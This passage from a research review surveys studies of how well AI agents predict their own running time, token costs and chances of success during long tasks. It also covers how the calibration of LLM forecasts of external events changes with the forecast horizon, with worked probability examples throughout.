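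Of the six tasks that required tools and several steps, GPT-4o completed two, in 8 and 12 seconds, and failed four after about ten minutes each. The failed runs took about 60 times as long as the successful ones, but GPT-4o had predicted they would take less than 4 times as long. A time forecast depends on the chance of success because an agent that gets stuck may keep working until something stops it.

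### Forecasts of tokens

Agents that overestimate their running time can still underestimate how many tokens they will use. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to predict their token use on 500 software-repair tasks. The agents could inspect the code and run commands first, but the correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39. Every model predicted too few tokens. Predictions for input tokens, the text that the model reads, stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions.

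Input grows faster than the number of rounds because the agent sends the whole history back to the model in every round. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, n rounds use 2,000 × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens. Ten rounds use 110,000 tokens and a hundred rounds use 10.1 million, about 92 times as many. An agent that scales its cost estimate in proportion to the number of rounds will greatly underestimate the cost of long tasks.

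Random variation between runs also limits how accurate these forecasts can be. Bai and colleagues ran each task four times with each model, and the highest token count was typically about twice the lowest, and in extreme cases 30 times the lowest.

The time a task would take a person only roughly predicts how many tokens an agent will use. Among tasks that experts expected to take a person less than 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Making the forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

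### What a clock adds

A clock helps an agent measure how much time has passed, but not predict how long a future task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long their finished runs had taken on 23 tasks. The answers were almost exact with a tool that reported elapsed time, and close without it, because logs contain timestamps and the durations of tool calls. When the researchers removed these cues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error rose from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the other two agents' errors reached a factor of about 2.6.

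Most of the increase for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra came from multiple-choice questions. Without those, the typical error was between 1.4 and 2.0 for all three agents. The version without time cues also left out the model's hidden reasoning, which probably took up most of the time on the multiple-choice questions.

Agents without a clock can estimate elapsed time from the amount of text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) reports that models associate the number of tokens in a conversation with the time it took. This works only when the amount of text increases with elapsed time. In Garikaparthi's experiments, GPT-4o's estimate for a ten-minute run was 30 seconds.

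An agent that is told the time may not use it. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already looked something up and the user then asked about it again. They varied how much time had passed, and people judged whether the agent should check again or rely on the earlier answer. A share price can be out of date within minutes, while a published regulation may stay the same for months.

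Without timestamps, none of the 18 models did much better than the 50% expected from guessing, and even with them, none scored above 65%. Many models looked things up more often when given timestamps, even when it was unnecessary. The Qwen3 models' reasoning rarely mentioned the timestamps. A general reminder to consider elapsed time barely helped any model, but more detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that giving an agent a clock may not be enough.

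### Ranges and records of past runs

None of these running-time studies asked for ranges. Garikaparthi even replaced any range that a model offered with its midpoint.

In the closest study, *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five models for a lower and upper limit on the resources they still needed. The resource was tokens in three of the four environments, and money, weeks and storage space in the fourth, a simulated warehouse. On software-repair tasks, the ranges contained the true value 44% of the time for GPT-5.2 Instant, 30% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for Qwen3-235B. The best result in any environment was 50%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse. Ranges that missed were more often too low than too high, including at the start of a task.

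These figures pool estimates from the whole run, not just those made before it started. They also can't be compared with a promised coverage such as 80%, because the study scored ranges on both whether they contained the true value and how narrow they were. A range wider than the true value gets no credit, even when the uncertainty is that large.

A record of past runs could supply better ranges than the agent does. Garikaparthi recommends keeping such records and tried a very small version, telling GPT-5 how wrong it had been on one earlier task. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on five tasks to 2.3 times on five others. Because the tasks differed, the feedback may not explain the improvement. Individual forecasts were still wrong by factors of 2 to 4.

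The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol show what a larger record might achieve. Its forecasts were about three times too long, and they were typically off by a factor of 3.8. If its proportional errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 82% of its forecasts would be too high, close to the 83% that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko observed. Under that assumption, dividing every forecast by three would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 2.6. An 80% interval would run from about a fifth of the corrected forecast to nearly five times it. A 15-minute forecast would become 5 minutes, with an interval from 1 to 23 minutes. A five-hour forecast would become 1 hour 40 minutes, with an interval from about 20 minutes to nearly 8 hours.

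The record would also need enough long runs to show whether proportional errors grow with task length.

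## How confidence changes while an agent works

During a run, an agent learns things it couldn't have learned from the task description, such as whether its first fix works. Its confidence that it will succeed at the whole task should change accordingly. Across four studies that recorded models' confidence during long runs, some models became more confident as they worked and others less, and these changes often poorly predicted which runs would succeed.

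### A forecast shouldn't drift in a predictable direction

Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success and is about to run its tests, which it expects to pass with probability 90%. If a pass would raise its confidence to 85%, a failure has to lower it to 35%, because the average over both results must equal the current estimate:

0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%

If the average came to 75% instead, the agent would already have a reason to say 75%. In general, if p_t is the agent's probability of success at step t, then

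p_t = E[p_(t+1) | everything the agent knows at step t]

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* points out that an unlikely large fall has to balance a likely small rise. An agent's confidence can therefore rise gradually in most runs without any error, as long as it drops sharply in a few. Researchers can detect drift only by averaging over many runs.

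An agent could also avoid drift by learning nothing and reporting 50% at every step. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a further test from the size of the changes. To pass, the sum of the squared changes in the agent's probability, counted until the outcome is known, must on average equal p(1 − p), where p is the starting probability.

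For example, a forecaster watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0% and stays there, so the squared changes add up to 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then moves to 0% or 100%, so the squared changes add up to 5/16. The average of the two totals is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75.

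If an agent starts at 50%, the squared changes in its confidence should therefore add up to 0.25 on average. If its confidence swings between 40% and 60% fifty times, those swings alone add up to 2, eight times the expected total. People tend to change their estimates too much. In a dataset of more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than the forecasters' gains in certainty justified.

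Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, ran similar tests on five frontier models that chose laboratory experiments over repeated rounds. All five overreacted to new results, especially in the first round. Random variation in a model's answers can look like overreaction, because a lower estimate usually follows an unusually high one. The models still overreacted after the researchers corrected for this. Anyone who applies such tests to an agent's stated confidence will need a similar correction.

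Models can also react too little. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures whether a model's starting belief predicts which way that belief will change next. Akke and colleagues report that the paper found models drifting back towards their starting beliefs when they forecast real events or reviewed academic papers.

### Why unfinished runs deserve less confidence late in a budget

The rule against drift means that an agent's average confidence should be as high at step 40 as at step 1, but only if the average includes runs that have already finished.

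Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with a limit of 50 steps each. It completes 20 of them at step 10, 20 at step 20, 10 at step 30, 6 at step 40 and 4 at step 50. It works on the other 40 until the limit without completing them. The agent knows immediately when it has completed a task. Until then, it knows only how many steps it has taken.

| Steps taken | Runs already successful | Runs unfinished | Unfinished runs that will succeed | Correct confidence in an unfinished run | Average over all 100 runs |
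|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 40 | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 | 33% | 60% |
| 30 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 20% | 60% |
| 40 | 56 | 44 | 4 | 9% | 60% |

Confidence in an unfinished run should fall from 60% to 9% by step 40, because most of the runs that were going to succeed have already ended. An agent that kept saying 60% would be correct on average at the start but overconfident by 51 percentage points at step 40. The average confidence over all runs stays at 60% if finished runs count as 100%.

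This fall in confidence depends on failing runs lasting longer than successful ones. If an agent usually gave up early on tasks it couldn't do, it should be more confident at step 40 of a run than at the start.

### Rising confidence on coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested for drift in their third experiment. Ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task but rarely reached that limit. After every call, the researchers told the model how many calls it had used and asked for its chance of fixing the problem with the remaining ones. They also told the model that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its success at the task.

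If a model finished after 30 calls, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to call 70. Every average therefore covers all 499 tasks and should stay flat if the model's estimates don't drift.

All ten models were overconfident throughout. The Claude Sonnet models raised their average estimates of success as they worked, moving further from their actual success rates. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, estimates did not generally improve as models became familiar with the task, and reasoning models did no better than the others.

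Over the first few steps, the Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUROC. Their confidence on tasks they went on to fail rose more slowly, but it kept rising, and AUROC eventually fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models became much better at telling successes from failures when the researchers asked them to judge their work after submitting it. Most OpenAI models instead improved gradually during the run. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning, AUROC was significantly higher after submission than after the first call.

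### Growing doubt that doesn't identify failures

Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as agents worked on a harder set of coding tasks. The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and require changes to about four files on average. The agents were built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and separate copies of the same models estimated the chance of success.

Before the run, the estimating copy could read the task and the code but couldn't run or change anything. For the mid-run estimates, it read the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the agent's steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code change. In a final version, it had to search for bugs in that change before giving an estimate.

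| When the copy gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| 25% of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% of the way through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the run, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

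Confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's. The researchers call this "cold feet". The drop brought the average estimates closer to the success rate, except that Claude Opus 4.5 ended up underconfident by 10 points.

The growing doubt didn't help identify failures. Average confidence in successful and failed runs stayed within 5 percentage points of each other throughout. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38). AUROC at the 75% checkpoint was close to random for GPT-5.2-Codex (0.53) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.52). Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but this is weak evidence because it had only 22 successes.

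Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. After the run, AUROC fell for all three models, from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible code change distracts a reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a model first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy change that used such a name, the model raised its estimate to 82%, but the change failed.

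Asking reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models. In one task, a library website had to return an extra field. An ordinary reviewer thought the one-line addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find problems noticed that another function would drop the field from the output and gave the change a 25% chance, and it did fail. The bug-finding reviews were longer and cost $0.52 each, compared with $0.23 for ordinary reviews.

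Searching for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence by 11 points on successful runs and 12 on failed ones. This made the model more cautious overall but didn't help it recognise bad work, and a simple correction to the ordinary estimates gave better calibration. Confidence fell more on failed runs than on successful ones for Gemini 3 Pro (18 points against 5) and Claude Opus 4.5 (16 against 8), so those models may have found real problems, though neither difference is statistically significant with 100 tasks.

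### Confidence that stays high when it should fall

In their ALFWorld experiment with simulated household chores, Lin and colleagues asked the agent at every step for the probability that the whole run would succeed. They compared the average estimate at each step with the success rate of the runs that reached that step. Qwen3.5-9B was somewhat underconfident over the first ten steps, with a signed gap of −0.117, and badly overconfident over the last ten steps of its 50-step budget, with a gap of +0.420.

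This happened for the same reason as in the invented example. Runs on the easiest type of chore averaged 16 steps and 97% succeeded, while runs on the hardest type averaged 46 steps and 14% succeeded. The runs still going after step 40 were therefore mostly failures.

The reported figures also imply that the agent's average confidence in unfinished runs stayed the same or rose when it should have dropped steeply. Since 51% of all runs succeeded, a gap of −0.117 over the first ten steps means that average confidence was at most about 40%. A gap of +0.420 over the last ten means that it was at least 42%, even if every run still going was about to fail.

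The older Llama-3.1-8B did worse. Its gap grew from +0.301 to +0.832, which means its average confidence rose from at most 62% to at least 83% in runs that had nearly exhausted their budget. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.293 across all steps, so it tended to be more confident in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded.

Lin and colleagues also tested a stronger model, the frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro, on their much shorter task, which allows up to six steps to look up articles and answer a question. On 300 questions from the HotpotQA dataset, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% correctly and took 2.7 steps on average. Its signed gap was +0.245 early and +0.608 late. The late figure comes from only 13 estimates, but the lower end of its interval is still +0.333. Qwen2.5-32B answered 66% of the same questions correctly, and its gap rose from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth.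 Overconfidence therefore grew among unfinished runs in all four combinations of model and task.

An agent could correct much of this error by using the step count. In ALFWorld, the forecast based only on the number of steps had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for Qwen3.5-9B's stated confidence in the whole task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports a similar result for a small Qwen model in three simulated environments. A forecast based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, while the agent's stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.58 before any training.

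A high AUROC during a run may only reflect that the task is easy or that the run has been long, so it doesn't prove that the agent can tell whether its current attempt is going well. Researchers can isolate the agent's judgement by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task after the same number of steps.

### Abandoned search paths

Confidence halfway through a run may also be uninformative because the agent later changes its approach. Li, Yu and colleagues studied this in *Last Step Matters* (2026), which looked at deep research, where an agent searches the web for hard-to-find answers. Five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, attempted 646 questions eight times each. They could make up to 80 tool calls per run and gave a confidence score with every call.

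The researchers divided each run of at least 11 steps into equal stages and measured how well the score at each stage predicted the outcome. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 at 90%, and 0.85 at the end. Scores based on the probabilities of the model's words did no better at any stage before the end. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five signals didn't beat stated confidence alone.

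Under the main prompt, agents estimated how likely the current step was to yield useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. Their mean confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% by the end, and 31% of the runs succeeded. These figures don't show how overconfident the agents were about their runs, because an agent can reasonably expect a useful search result 77% of the time and still answer only 31% of questions correctly.

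The prompt could also explain the weak predictions, so Li and colleagues tried two other wordings with one of the models. Both asked for the probability that the current path would lead to the correct answer. AUROC again stayed low until near the end.

Even with this wording, the estimate covers only the agent's current path, not the whole run. Suppose an agent can try four independent search paths, each with a 30% chance of finding the answer. Its overall chance of success is 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76%, but the correct estimate for the current path is 30%. That estimate becomes irrelevant if the agent abandons the path.

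Li and colleagues found that agents often change their approach. They searched the records for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one change in 87% of runs on BrowseComp, the benchmark with the longest searches. The average was 8.5 changes per run. A check against human labels suggests that the method missed about a quarter of the changes.

In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Over four searches, it looked first for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters who had taught a Nobel laureate, and finally combined the clues. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% during these searches, then jumped to 85% once it found the right person. The agent gave its first two scores, 70% and 65%, to a line of search it soon abandoned, and its lowest score to the search that led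 to the answer.

In the five steps before an agent's last change of path, its confidence was nearly unrelated to correctness, with correlations below 0.15. Five steps after the change, the correlations had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Question difficulty alone doesn't explain this rise, because it appeared at every difficulty level. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp questions of medium difficulty, AUROC rose from 0.54 just before the last change to 0.82 five steps after it, and it rose by similar amounts on easy and hard questions.

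This doesn't prove that changes of path make early confidence uninformative, because the steps after the last change are also closer to the answer. An agent might judge its chances better there even if it had followed one path from the start. Command-line tasks are a useful comparison because commands have lasting effects, which make it harder to start again. Agents changed approach in only half of these runs, about twice per run on average. Halfway through, the AUROC of three models was between 0.66 and 0.78.

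However, by the same explanation, mid-run estimates should also be useful on SWE-bench Pro, where agents make lasting changes to code too. Kaddour and colleagues found almost no useful estimates there, but the estimates in their study came from separate copies of the model, which may be worse at judging a run than the agent working on it.

### Retrying afterwards or stepping in midway

A warning must come before the end of a run to prevent wasted work. On the research tasks, flagging runs in which the agent's confidence was below 80% at the halfway point gave many false alarms. Only 68% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so stopping them would end about one successful run for every two failures. When the same rule was applied at the end of the run, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, but the rule missed more than half of all failures.

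Li and colleagues compared two published ways of acting on an agent's confidence. In one, the agent pauses whenever its confidence drops below 80%, reflects and makes a new plan. In the other, it finishes the run and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again with a note that the previous answer was probably wrong, making up to ten attempts. With a similar number of steps, retrying after a full run gave more correct answers than replanning partway through, for both models and on all three benchmarks.

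Timing may not be the only reason, because a retry also gives the agent a fresh start and an answer to rule out. Retrying is easy here because searching the web changes nothing. An agent that has sent emails or altered a database can't simply start over, so an early warning is more useful to it, even if that warning is less reliable.

Another model may give better early warning of failure than the agent's own confidence. In one test, the newer model GLM-5.1 read GLM-4.7's partial records and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for GLM-4.7's own confidence. By the end, GLM-4.7's confidence was better, at 0.93 against 0.81. The test was small and used only one pair of models, but it suggests that a monitor should look for signs that the agent is stuck during the run and ask for its confidence at the end.

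### Why the studies disagree about direction

The four studies seem to contradict each other about whether confidence rises or falls, but they measured different things.

| Study | Who gives the estimate | Runs in each average | Position in the run | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent | All runs, with the last estimate carried forward | Number of tool calls | Rose for Claude Sonnet models, fell substantially only for GPT-4o |
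| Kaddour and colleagues | A separate copy of the model | All runs | Fraction of the finished run | Fell during the run, but was higher again for the finished code |
| Lin and colleagues, ALFWorld | The working agent | Unfinished runs only | Number of steps | Stayed level or rose for Qwen3.5-9B, rose for Llama-3.1-8B |
| Li and colleagues | The working agent | Runs of at least 11 steps | Fraction of the finished run | Fell from 77% halfway to 65% at the end |

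An agent that estimates its own chances of success has just explained to itself why its next step makes sense. The separate copies in the SWE-bench Pro experiment were told to consider whether the approach was sound and whether the agent showed signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates jumped from 17% to 61%, but they came from two copies with different information. The first had read three-quarters of the agent's record, while the second saw the finished code instead. The rule against drift doesn't apply to this jump because it covers a single forecaster who keeps all its earlier information.

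How average confidence should change during a task depends on which runs are included. It should stay flat when finished runs remain in the average, as on SWE-bench Verified, and fall when successful runs drop out, as in ALFWorld.

Measuring position as a fraction of the finished run can also make a perfectly calibrated agent seem to lose confidence as it works. An agent at step 5 doesn't know whether it is halfway through a ten-step run or a tenth of the way through a fifty-step one. In the invented example with 100 tasks, 60% of the runs succeed, but the correct estimates average 55% at the quarter mark, 44% at the halfway mark and 35% at the three-quarter mark. Failed runs last longer, so their halfway marks come later, when the agent has more reason for doubt.

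Run length can't fully explain Kaddour and colleagues' results, though. In the invented example, the correct estimate at the halfway mark averages 51% for successful runs and 33% for failed ones, but the models' estimates in their study hardly differed between the two groups.

The choice between grouping estimates by step number and by fraction of the finished run can even make underconfidence look like overconfidence. In the HotpotQA runs, Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident at the first step. But when Lin and colleagues grouped its estimates by fraction of the finished run, it was overconfident in the first quarter. Two-thirds of the runs had exactly three steps, so their first step came a third of the way through. Only runs with four or more steps had estimates in the first quarter, and those runs failed more often.

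Some of the disagreement must come from differences between the models. Given the same instructions and the same 499 tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident while GPT-4o became less so. A developer can't assume that one model's confidence will change the way another's did, and none of the four studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

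## Predictions and plans that reach further into the future

An agent's uncertainty about things it doesn't control, such as a share price or an election, should usually grow with the forecast horizon. The rate depends on how the quantity behaves, so no single rule gives it. A forecast of the agent's own working time is different, because the agent can make it come true by stopping early.

### How fast a forecast should widen

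A share price is close to a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of earlier ones. The variances of independent changes add up, so the spread of possible outcomes after h days is

spread(h) = σ√h

where σ is the typical change in one day. If σ is 1%, the spread is about 5.5% at 30 days and 9.5% at 90. Tripling the horizon makes the interval 1.7 times as wide, not three times.

Other quantities keep returning to an average. Suppose a hotel's occupancy closes a tenth of the gap to its usual level each day, apart from a random change of typical size σ. The share of the gap that remains after a day is φ = 0.9, and

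spread(h) = σ √((1 − φ^(2h)) / (1 − φ²))

If σ is 1 percentage point, the spread is 2.2 points at 10 days and stays just under 2.3 from 30 days on. An agent that used the random-walk formula for the hotel would make its 90-day interval four times as wide as it should be.

The spread can also grow faster than the square root of the horizon. Suppose the agent's estimate of the share's average daily gain is typically off by τ = 0.05 percentage points. That error repeats every day, so its total effect grows in proportion to the horizon, and the total spread is √(hσ² + h²τ²).

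| Horizon | Random walk | Random walk with uncertain trend | Returns to its average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 days | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 30 days | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
| 90 days | 9.5 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| 365 days | 19.1 | 26.4 | 2.3 |

Uncertainty about the trend barely widens a one-month interval but widens a one-year interval by more than a third. It matters far more when growth compounds. If an epidemic grows by a factor of between 1.8 and 2.2 each week, the high forecast is 1.5 times the low one after two weeks and 7.4 times after ten.

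### Yes-or-no events

As the horizon grows, a forecast of whether something will be true on a given date should move towards the base rate, the share of the time it is normally true. Suppose it rains on 20% of days, and a rainy day follows another rainy day 60% of the time. If it is raining today, the chance of rain h days from now is

20% + 80% × 0.5^h

That gives 60% tomorrow, 40% the day after and 21% in a week. An agent that moved towards 50% instead would discard information it has. Its expected Brier score on distant days would be 0.25, compared with 0.16 for an agent that predicts 20%.

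A base rate can also be well above 50%. In a test on past cancer trials, *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) found that 75% of the trials were completed, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 66% to 71%. Three of the four models still scored much better than a forecaster who gave every trial the base rate. The fourth, from DeepSeek, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials and scored worse than that forecaster.

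The question "Will it happen by date X?" is different because the probability cannot fall as X moves later. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in any year, it has a 0.9% chance of happening within a month and a 41% chance within five years. For other events, the probability may level off below 100%, since they may never happen. An agent that gives 40% for "by June" and 30% for "by December" of the same year has contradicted itself, and anyone can see the error before the outcome is known.

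A forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. A 10% forecast made in January for the end of the year should be about 5% in July if the event hasn't happened. This is consistent with the rule against predictable drift, because the event could have happened by July, which would have raised the forecast to 100%.

### Live tests

The fairest tests use questions that nobody can answer yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 such questions. Some come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the chances of future events. The others come from data series such as share prices. Each data-series question requires eight forecasts, from 7 days to 10 years ahead (ForecastBench, 2025).

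That design could show how calibration changes with the horizon, but the headline scores pool all horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems' pooled scores are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Seventeen submissions rank above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard of data-series questions. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on statistical extrapolation.

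The parity result is mostly evidence about short horizons. A system typically joins the preliminary leaderboard about ten days after submitting its forecasts, when only its 7-day forecasts on data series can have come due. It joins the main leaderboard after 50 days, when its 90-day forecasts are still open. ForecastBench began in 2024, so nobody can score its three-year forecasts yet.

On questions from prediction platforms, the simplest baseline is to copy the current market price. *The copier line* compared 527 ForecastBench entries with that baseline and found 442 significantly worse. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. The best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 5.67 points above the baseline, and the superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it. On this scale, constant 50% forecasts score 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. Earlier in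 2026, Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, had put superforecasters 4.5 points ahead of the nearest AI system on these questions in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), another live test, does look at lead time. Several models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them as the outcome approached. Over 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, effectively a tie. GPT-5 was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.042 against 0.069. Both comparisons pool all lead times longer than three hours. The models could also see the market price, and 76% of the events were in sport, so the results may not carry over to slower-moving subjects.

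### Tests on past events

Live tests of long horizons take years, so researchers often use events that have already happened and try to hide the outcomes. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, asked ten models about 150 markets on the exchange Kalshi, at five points in each market's life. The median market lasted 89 days. The models could search the web for material from before each forecast date, but they couldn't see the price. Lee and colleagues measured skill relative to the market:

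skill = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A positive value means that the model beat the market.

| Model | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
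| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 |

Four of the ten models beat the market just after opening, and none did just before closing. The models' forecasts may still have improved, but more slowly than the market's. For example, if the market's Brier score fell from 0.20 to 0.03 and a model's fell from 0.166 to 0.055, the model's skill relative to the market would drop from +0.17 to −0.83 even though its error had shrunk by two-thirds. With only 150 markets and no confidence intervals, the small early advantages could also be luck. An agent that can see a market price should still rely on it more as the deadline approaches.

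Tests like this one can leak answers. Lee and colleagues used only markets that closed after the latest training cutoff the models' developers had stated, but stated cutoffs and search filters can both be wrong. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses an earlier result in which a model narrowly beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, with Brier scores of 0.0934 and 0.0952. Confusion about the cutoff and wrong dates in Google's index could have let the model see later information. The model also won only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts didn't get. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* describes a stricter design, in which agents research 1,907 past questions using a frozen copy of the web. This can't remove anything a model learned in training, and the headline score again combines all the horizons.

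Forecasting events in a simulated world avoids both leaked answers and the long wait for outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave models a report on turn 60 of Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, and asked about turns 90 to 270. On yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score of nine models, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 at turn 90 to a peak of 0.287 at turn 210, and was 0.264 at turn 270. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the models' average at turns 210 and 270.

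The models did worse still on amounts, such as how much gold a civilisation would have. *ForecastBench-Sim* scores these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. The average error was 4.8 times as large at turn 270 as at turn 90. Some of this growth is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't predict a war 200 turns away. But the models also gave the wrong ranges. For each treasury, they forecast a level that it had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the last two horizons, about half of the treasuries ended up below that level.

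In a pilot, ten people answered 24 of these questions, and their average forecast did no better than spreading probability evenly over the options. The pilot is too small to compare people with models.

### Intervals at long range

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that, on the four types of Freeciv question where a decline was common, only 61% of outcomes at turn 270 fell below the models' stated 90th percentile. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which should contain 80% of outcomes, therefore contained at most 61%.

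They also gave models 12 weeks of unlabeled measles counts from past outbreaks in the United States. At 16 weeks, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, so most forecasts were far too low. The more capable models set higher upper limits, which covered more of the outcomes, but their CRPS was worse. Coverage doesn't measure the width of a range or the size of a miss. If 500 people fall ill, a range of 100 to 100,000 covers the outcome, but it is less useful to a hospital ordering beds than a range of 100 to 400, which misses it.

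More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead and worse ones 16 weeks ahead. The same reversal appeared in Freeciv. Merrill and colleagues traced it to growth that speeds up and then stops. More capable models were better at spotting the growth and projected it further, so they overshot by more when it stopped. They also did worse in simulated epidemics, where cases grow exponentially until an intervention. When growth was linear, they did better, even though the series also crashed.

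Scores on yes-or-no questions don't show this failure because the penalty for each question is capped. If the question is whether there will be more than 400 cases, and 500 people fall ill, forecasts of 1,000 and 1,000,000 get the same credit. On the Freeciv questions, more capable models had better Brier scores but worse long-range CRPS. ForecastBench uses yes-or-no questions, so their good results there are weak evidence that their ranges are wide enough.

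Knowing that a trend might break didn't reliably help. When forecasting Brazilian prices from 1985–1989 data, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation. It followed the trend anyway, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. Telling models that the trend might not continue made no difference on hyperinflation or COVID-19 data. Naming the country and start date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, so that more capable models did better, but naming the series didn't help for hyperinflation. The models may have read about these events, which makes the failures more striking.

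*QuantSightBench* found undercoverage on real numerical questions too, with the weakest model's 90% intervals covering only 61.5% of outcomes. It doesn't separate near forecasts from distant ones, so it doesn't show whether coverage falls with horizon. Coverage does drop as the answer gets larger, from above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% on answers above 100,000.

### What statistical models do better

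Statistical models can keep their intervals well calibrated for longer, at least on average. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tested Google's TimesFM-3, a neural network trained on many kinds of data series, on simulated data. Its 80% intervals covered 79% of outcomes one step ahead and 81% over all 12 steps, though coverage on individual scenarios ranged from 58% to 92%. Intervals from classical formulas were further off on average.

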